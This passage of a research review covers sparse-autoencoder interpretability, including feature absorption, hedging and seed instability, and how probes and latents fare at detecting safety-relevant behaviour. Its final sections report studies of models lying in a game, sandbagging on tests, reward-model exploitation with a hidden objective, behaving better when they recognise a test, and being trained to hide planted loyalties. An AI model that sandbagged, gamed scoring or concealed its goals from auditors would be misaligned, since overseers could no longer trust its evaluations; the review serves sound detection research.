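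Nobody appears to have shown such a code in a large language model. Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers could learn one but didn't test any. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a nonlinear representation. One earlier candidate, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, seemed to represent the board nonlinearly until other researchers found a linear representation of it. But most causal methods test only directions and subspaces, so they would seldom find an example even if many existed.

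### If any map is allowed

The natural remedy is to let the search use nonlinear functions. A common framework for this is causal abstraction, which asks whether a network behaves like a simpler algorithm when one intervenes on both. The algorithm has some inner variable, such as "these two shapes are the same". A reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, rewrites the network's activation as a new list of coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The test then has four steps:

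1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and apply $\phi$ to both activations.
2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its output matches that of the algorithm after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually require $\phi$ to be a rotation, and so assume that the variable is encoded in a linear subspace.

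Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such restriction, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms, because for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map makes them match perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always give different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Transformers roughly satisfy these assumptions. Since each input has a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table that identifies both inputs and sends the swapped coordinates to an activation that gives the required answer.

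Such maps can also be built in practice. The team trained them on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the algorithm's inner variable is the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A rotation came close to perfect accuracy only once the 410-million-parameter model had been fully trained. If a method can locate a variable in a network that has learned nothing, its success reflects the map rather than the network.

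### Restrict the maps or test them on new cases

One response is to return to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues advise this when there is reason to think the variable is linear, but they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. Using only linear maps would also miss any onion representations. That may matter little at present, because the weekday circles and the number helix, which Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence for nonlinear encoding, both lie in linear subspaces that linear maps can find.

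The trouble is that linear maps can also invent features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained a map on Pythia-1B to find a variable that makes the verb plural if the subject is a woman. English has no such rule. Let $u$ be a coordinate that records gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let $v$ be one that controls the verb, with negative values giving the singular. The map can use the coordinates $p = v + u$ and $q = u$. Copying $p$ from the source to the base while keeping $q$ fixed gives

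$$v' = v_{\mathrm{source}} + (u_{\mathrm{source}} - u_{\mathrm{base}})$$

If $v$ is −0.5 for both sentences, swapping from "woman" into "man" raises $v$ to 1.5, and the verb becomes plural. The map has connected two directions that are separate in the model.

Another example is more plausible. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one, and a benchmark had proposed that models do too. Rotations could not find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Ablating the two dimensions that map used lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, but the geometry also suggests that the model makes little use of these dimensions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separates the inputs lines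 up with the one that changes the output, but for the carry variable the two were perpendicular.

Another reply, from Geiger and colleagues, is that an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but that this explains little. We want an explanation to predict what a network will do on inputs we haven't tried, and a map that works as a lookup table can't do that. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

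Testing for generalization screens out lookup tables well, but it is less effective against parasites. The false gender rule worked on held-out sentences and should keep working wherever the model has the same two directions. Ablation is more useful against parasites. Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation, and removing Haiku's character-count subspace mainly harmed its line breaks. The carry variable fails this test. The weekday experiments changed the model's answer by changing the circle, but they didn't show how much removing only the circle harms calendar arithmetic.

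## Why does one concept split across many latents, or go missing from the one named after it?

A dictionary needs many latents to cover a curve because no single direction can represent a curve. But an SAE can also split a concept across many latents, or put it in the wrong ones, even when the model stores it along a single direction. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, and a dictionary can often do this better when its latents don't match the model's features.

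### Splitting and composition

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace a single latent as the dictionary grows. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described it in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they enlarged a one-layer transformer's dictionary from 512 latents to more than 131,000. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

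Sparsity favors splitting because one specific latent can replace two more general ones. Suppose the model represents a comma as "punctuation" plus "comma". A dictionary with a latent for each part needs two active latents on every comma, but a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the comma just as well. If every punctuation mark gets its own latent of this kind, the general latent is no longer needed. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the dictionary then has no latent for "punctuation", even though the model may be using that concept.

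Training for sparsity also encourages latents that combine unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colors and three shapes. Six latents, three for color and three for shape, can describe every colored shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, so a large dictionary may learn a "blue square" latent even if the model handles color and shape separately.

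Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. They approximated the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 SAE using a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four meta-latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents identified the correct latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the meta-latents explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The result also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself combines these parts to represent Einstein.

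In a second experiment, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents reduced the reconstruction error because they added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others increased it because they duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Enlarging an SAE therefore adds some missing information and changes how existing information is divided among latents. The researchers doubt that an SAE of any size would give a complete list of indivisible features.

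### How "starts with L" goes silent on "lion"

Splitting is fairly easy to spot because it leaves several latents with sensible labels. In feature absorption, the general latent looks unchanged but does not activate on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its role. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and proved that the usual training objective favors it.

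Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with L" and $f_2$ its direction for "lion", both of length one and at right angles. "Lion" always starts with L, so the activation on that word is $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs it with two active latents of strength 1. Now let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption. Subtract $\delta f_2$ from the encoder direction of the L latent, and add $\delta f_1$ to the decoder direction of the "lion" latent. On "lion", the L latent's strength falls to $1 - \delta$, the other stays at 1, and the reconstruction is

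$$(1 - \delta)\, f_1 + 1 \cdot (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. The sparsity penalty is based on the total strength, $2 - \delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = 1$. At that point the L latent is inactive on "lion", so one fewer latent is active. On "lamp", the L latent still has strength 1.

Many SAEs keep their decoder directions at length one, so absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by less. The "lion" latent then needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the total falls from 2 to about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its $K$ active latents to represent something else. In all these cases the reconstruction is perfect, so absorption doesn't affect the variance unexplained or the loss recovered.

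Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. If the general feature also varied in strength, absorption was partial. When both features were present, the general feature's latent was active at about a fifth of its usual strength, or inactive if the general feature was weaker than usual.

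### How common absorption is

The same paper traces a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words that start with S but inactive on "short", which instead activated a latent for variants of that word. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for the letter S as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the probe's direction from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

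To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe classified correctly even though none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if some other latent overlapped with the probe's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. In a later comparison on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 40 active latents per token.

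The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out words where several latents absorb the concept together or where the general latent is only weakly active. First letters are also unusually easy to test, since anyone can check the right answer for every word. Measuring absorption for a concept like deception would require reliable labels.

### When the dictionary is too small

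Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, it reduces its error by mixing some of the other feature into the same latent.

Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone 30 percent of the time, $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together 10 percent of the time, and the SAE has one latent and no bias terms. A latent that points along $f_1$ has an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses $f_2$ whenever that occurs. Tilting it about 17 degrees toward $f_2$ lowers the error to 0.07. The tilt adds a small error when $f_1$ occurs alone but reduces the larger error when both features occur, and squaring gives larger errors more weight. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, since $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$ and the tilted latent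 is active no more often than a pure one would be. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the feature that lacks its own latent.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones. For example, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took its direction mostly from an existing latent for "rel", an attribute used to link style sheets and other files. Hedging occurred in every dictionary tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer. Even the largest dictionaries miss features, so some blending is probably normal. It makes latents less accurate for both detection and steering.

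### Same data, different dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a different random seed can give a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order and matched their latents one to one. They counted two latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent were shared for Pythia-160M and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B. When they trained SAEs on Pythia with nine different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had no counterpart under another seed, so whether someone looking for that concept found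 it would have depended on the seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. The table compares several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activity threshold for each latent.

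| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the model's loss, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation. So the choice of seed is unlikely to hide a concept that the model uses all the time. The evidence is weaker for rare behaviors, because rare latents are the least likely to recur across seeds. More training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

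Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are often different sets of axes for the same region, just as many pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane. In their artificial dataset, 80 features were in general positions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared under nearly every seed. The SAEs did find the plane, but its 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also covered much the same region, but its effective size was roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, far too many to interpret as a single concept.

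Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that one can largely predict which latents are stable without training more SAEs. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64 percent with 64 latents active per token, 56 percent with 128, and 3 percent with 256. The last figure is low partly because most latents in those dictionaries were hardly ever active. For the SAEs with 64 active latents, a classifier using six statistics from a single run distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 using only how often a latent is active. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models.

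The best single predictor of whether a latent recurred in the other dictionary was crowding, the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. The team had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to allow more freedom in choosing axes. They checked whether crowded latents were matching the wrong neighbor, but matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. It is still unclear how this fits with the idea that instability comes from a free choice of axes.

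Stability across seeds is also a useful check on labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few latents recurred, but many still received labels that accurately predicted their activity.

### Latents that point the right way and do nothing

Most of these comparisons match latents by direction, which can mislead. A latent's decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder determines when it is active. Bal's July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this difference in a toy model that stored 22 features well in eight dimensions. It matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

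A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features by the standard of 0.90 cosine similarity. Two of the matched latents had similarities above 0.999 but were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a worse SAE, 3 of the 18 recovered features had matches that were inactive in the same way. An earlier run found 17 inactive matches out of 22 in the worse SAE, but most of those fell below the 0.90 standard.

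Both failures in the better SAE came from pairs of features that the toy model stored in opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Since latents can't be negative, that latent was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Forcing it to a negative value produced the missing feature, with an effect 200 to 300 times as large as the average effect on other features. The latent could therefore be used to steer the missing feature but not to monitor it. Checking the sign of the match would have revealed the problem, but many comparisons ignore the sign.

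There is little evidence from real models so far. Bal tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 and lowered the standard for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents was never active on its concept. One latent was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### What a good label score can hide

A label describes only the texts on which a latent is active. The usual way of scoring labels rarely turns up texts where the concept is present but the latent is inactive. Suppose 4 words in 100 start with L, and the latent for L is inactive on half of them. Someone tests the label on 100 words where the latent is active and 100 random words where it isn't. All the active words start with L, and so do about 2 of the inactive ones. The label is right on about 198 of the 200 words, a score of 99 percent, even though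 the latent misses half of its concept, and the score would be even higher for a rarer concept.

A monitor built on one latent would have the same gaps, with no indication of where they are. The gaps would follow a pattern, because absorption happens where a specific case has its own latent. A latent labeled "deception" might respond to unusual lies but not to some familiar kind of fraud. Causal tests can miss these cases too. Ablating the "deception" latent on an example of that fraud would change nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept there. To find the gaps, researchers have to collect examples of the concept independently of the latent and count how many it misses.

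### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, attack absorption directly. Several dictionaries of increasing size share the same latents, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

summed over the chosen sizes. Suppose "starts with L" is among the first 2,048 latents and "lion" comes later. If the L latent were silent on "lion", the smallest dictionary would lose that part of the activation with nothing to replace it, so absorption no longer pays.

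Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, the largest with 65,536 latents. At 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and each first letter needed one latent on average instead of three. Explained variance fell from 72 to 70 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of "lion" to the L latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues proposed balancing the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy example, the right weight made the two effects nearly cancel out. On Gemma, weighting each dictionary at three quarters of the next larger one improved several measures over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. The team doesn't expect a single set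 of weights to work for every latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs.

The simplest remedy for seed dependence is to use an older ReLU SAE, though it explained about 6 percentage points less variance in the GPT-2 comparison. Another is to pool several runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They combined the latents from differently seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained them a little further. The resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, but the method requires training several SAEs to get one. It also discards the latents that seldom recur, some of which may represent something real. A third option is to treat a group of unstable latents as a single subspace,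 which is easier to reproduce, but someone still has to work out what the subspace represents.

Lastly, a probe can combine many latents, and Chanin and colleagues trained probes on up to 15 at a time. In one SAE, the letter L had separate latents for capital and lowercase, and a probe that used both did clearly better than a probe that used only one of them. Combining latents works well for splitting but less well for absorption, where "lion", "lamp" and "letter" may each have their own latent and the probe would need all of them. A probe on the raw activations doesn't use the SAE's dictionary, and it identified first letters better than the best-matching latents from any SAE in the study. But training any probe takes labeled examples, so it can only find concepts that someone has already thought to look for.

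## What has happened when researchers searched for a specific safety-relevant behavior?

Researchers can test a tool most directly on a behavior they already know is present, whether because they trained it into the model, saw it in the outputs or have labels for it. In such tests from 2025 and 2026, SAEs mostly did worse than simpler methods at detecting something researchers had named in advance. SAEs did better when researchers could compare a model before and after the training that caused the behavior.

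### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt's label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request was still labeled harmful when a jailbreak, a wording that gets around a model's refusals, made the model comply.

The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected latents to have an advantage here because a plain linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the main concepts.

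The plain probe instead generalized better than the probes that used SAE latents. Its AUC was 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents worked almost perfectly on prompts from the same sources as the training data, but noticeably less well on the new ones. The public SAEs had not been trained on replies from the chat model, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

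Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. When the team trained a linear probe on the public SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC on the new prompts fell by 0.048. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. On held-out prompts from the familiar sources, AUC fell by only 0.002, and the team would have missed the problem if it had tested only on those.

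Smith and colleagues suggest several other causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or represent them imperfectly because of problems such as absorption. It may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents relevant ones, so choosing only a few latents would not make the relevant ones more likely to be picked. They guess that several of these causes apply. The plain probe's success doesn't show that Gemma has a single variable for harmful intent.

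The SAE did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, and it worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and similar differences, which probably helped the plain probe too. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

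### Probes on 113 datasets

A result for one concept in one model may be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Most of the tasks have little to do with safety. The paper reports its main tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeats the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

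The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The team compared them with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the team chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Anyone building a probe could follow the same procedure, and it prevents SAE probes from looking better merely because someone tried many and reported the best.

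With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result got slightly worse. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not improve the average result under any of these conditions.

A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined latents from all the tokens in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6 percent when only the SAE probes used all the tokens. When both used all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

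A latent labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the texts it was based on but did not specify the language. A safety monitor built on such a latent could miss a request because the user wrote in French.

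Again, latents were good at exposing bad data. In a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent was active on many plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels in a sample. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. However, the team found that logistic regression could also have exposed the bad labels.

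Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give probes only a mild advantage. Their result is therefore better evidence of what SAEs are useful for than of whether latents match features.

### Lying to win a game

A latent could in principle detect harmful intent from the words of the prompt. Strategic lying is harder to detect this way because a good lie reads like an honest statement. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models with a game in which the model secretly leads one of two factions. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and a truthful answer probably loses the game. The rules forbid lying, but the next president can pardon it. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only a few trials.

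The team then looked at which latents were active during the lies. In Gemma 2, latents labeled "deception and betrayal," "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active.

Steering did not work much better. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team amplified and suppressed more than 100 latents with relevant labels, usually one at a time. Suppressing a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, which showed that the method could work. Suppressing deception latents did not stop the model from lying about its faction. Suppressing three at once occasionally did, but made the text much less coherent. Amplifying a latent for people falling for tricks could make the model lie where it otherwise would not, which gives that label some causal support.

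The labels may be wrong for this purpose. A latent gets the label "deception" because it is active on texts about deception, such as novels and news reports, but a model that falsely claims to be a Liberal is writing about voting and trust. Absorption could also explain the result. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the computation may be distributed over many parts of the model. The model also may not represent the answer as a lie, since it was prompted to play ruthlessly to win. The study was small and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary, so it gives little reason to prefer one of these explanations.

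In a second experiment, the team used 149 prompts that invited Llama to trade on inside information. Latent activations, analyzed without their labels, formed separate clusters for replies that made the trade and replies that refused. This looks more promising, but the latents that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and data fields, so they may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than a decision to break the rules.

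### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute had a red team prepare five models and a blue team try to work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of computer-security challenges. Two of the three benign models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The third was a copy of the weaker Llama, padded with layers that did nothing.

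The blue team worked for 160 hours without being allowed to train the models, then got another 80 hours in which it could. The table shows the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
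| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for a benign model. Its errors in the first phase came mainly from reading transcripts and trying different prompts.

The blue team also trained deception probes on activations from models told to make statements as an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave clearly higher scores on Cedar across many tasks, but the team did not trust them enough to act on this, and reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Its caution was reasonable, because double negatives set off the probes on both Baobab and Oak. Later analysis also showed that the probes scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password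 unlocked its full ability. The probes could therefore have caught Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, but they would also have raised false alarms.

Training worked better than either approach. After Cedar was trained on a single correct answer, its performance rose sharply on many tasks, which exposed its sandbagging. The same training improved some benign models, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred.

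Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. In both sandbagging models, some of the most active latents concerned programming errors, hedging or refusal. One latent, labeled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect, was more active in Cedar on test questions than on ordinary chat, but its activity correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was underperforming. The original Llama also looked suspicious, although it was not sandbagging. Its most active latent on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, though it had refused nothing. The researchers were divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

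The models may also have had no "deliberate underperformance" feature to find. A model trained to copy a weaker model's outputs might learn to underperform without representing itself as holding back. Cedar's raised deception scores are evidence against this explanation, but there was no comparable result for Oak. Taylor and colleagues expect that a model that reasons about whether to sandbag could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the investigation.

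### Searches that succeeded

The clearest success came from OpenAI. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents in four steps:

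1. Run the original and the misaligned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record each latent's average activity.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most.
3. Steer with each of them, and keep the 10 that most strongly control misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.
4. Read the texts on which those 10 are most active, to work out what they represent.

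The most effective latent represented what the team called a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The latent was active in every misaligned model the team examined, and its activity could distinguish those models from aligned ones. In some cases its activity signaled misalignment before the team's tests of sampled answers showed any.

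This result meets the activity and influence criteria about as well as any published case. It does not establish exclusivity, because the other nine latents also control misalignment, and suppressing one latent on 44 prompts does not test other routes. The method also needs prompts that already elicit the behavior. It explained a behavior the researchers could already see, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

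In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, which Marks, Treutlein and coworkers reported in 2025, the auditors had to discover the behavior themselves. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. They used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success is not evidence that SAEs alone would have been enough. The team that failed had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data. Unlike the sandbagging game, the audit included no benign models, so it could not test whether a team would report a problem in a model that had none.

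Later in 2025, during Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers identified internal directions related to this awareness and suppressed them. Misaligned behavior then became more common in some tests, which suggests that the model had behaved better partly because it recognized the test.

### What separates the finds from the misses

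Planted behaviors do not seem much easier or harder to find than natural ones. Auditors found the hidden objective but mostly missed the sandbagging, though researchers had planted both. Emergent misalignment was a side effect of training on something else, and an SAE helped explain it. The lies in the game arose without special training, and the deception latents did not detect them.

A better candidate explanation is that SAEs more readily learn concepts that leave visible traces in text. They learned latents for living rooms, question marks and a toxic way of speaking, but a model leaves few such traces when it lies about its faction or imitates a weaker model. This can't be the whole explanation, because harmful intent often shows in the wording of a request and no single latent captured it.

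Having something to compare the model with probably matters more. Wang and colleagues had the same model before and after the harmful training, which let them discard all but 1,000 of 2.1 million latents before interpreting any. But the blue team in the sandbagging game could not try to identify the original models, and could compare the suspects only with one weak model known to be benign. In the later SAE analysis, some of the clearest differences appeared when the researchers compared Cedar with the original Llama and with Cedar's unlocked version, neither of which the blue team had.

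None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. Half of the models learned the behavior from example conversations, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method.

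An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as raw text, outside its role as an assistant. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent. Other internal tools, including one that describes activations in words, helped on some models.

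The tools' success depended heavily on how a model had acquired the behavior. On document-trained models, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. Its gains on conversation-trained models were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Internal tools also helped more on document-trained models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on those with the milder training against confession. On conversation-trained models, the rate stayed near 34 percent. A model that has read descriptions of its own behavior can presumably repeat them, while one that has only practiced the behavior may be unable to describe it.

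*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79, across its suite of models with planted biases, between how often a model stated its bias and how often an auditor found the bias by questioning the model. An audit may therefore be easy because the model states its bias unusually often. Success on such models is little evidence that an audit would find a behavior never described in the training text.

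The weak result for SAEs in *AuditBench* may also be partly due to how they were used. The SAE tool showed the agent which latents were active on 50 generic prompts. Those prompts might not activate any latent related to a secret loyalty that affects only answers about one country. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools producing useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, could not separate signal from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A more skilled investigator might therefore learn more from the same latents.

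### Whether interventions on latents are localized

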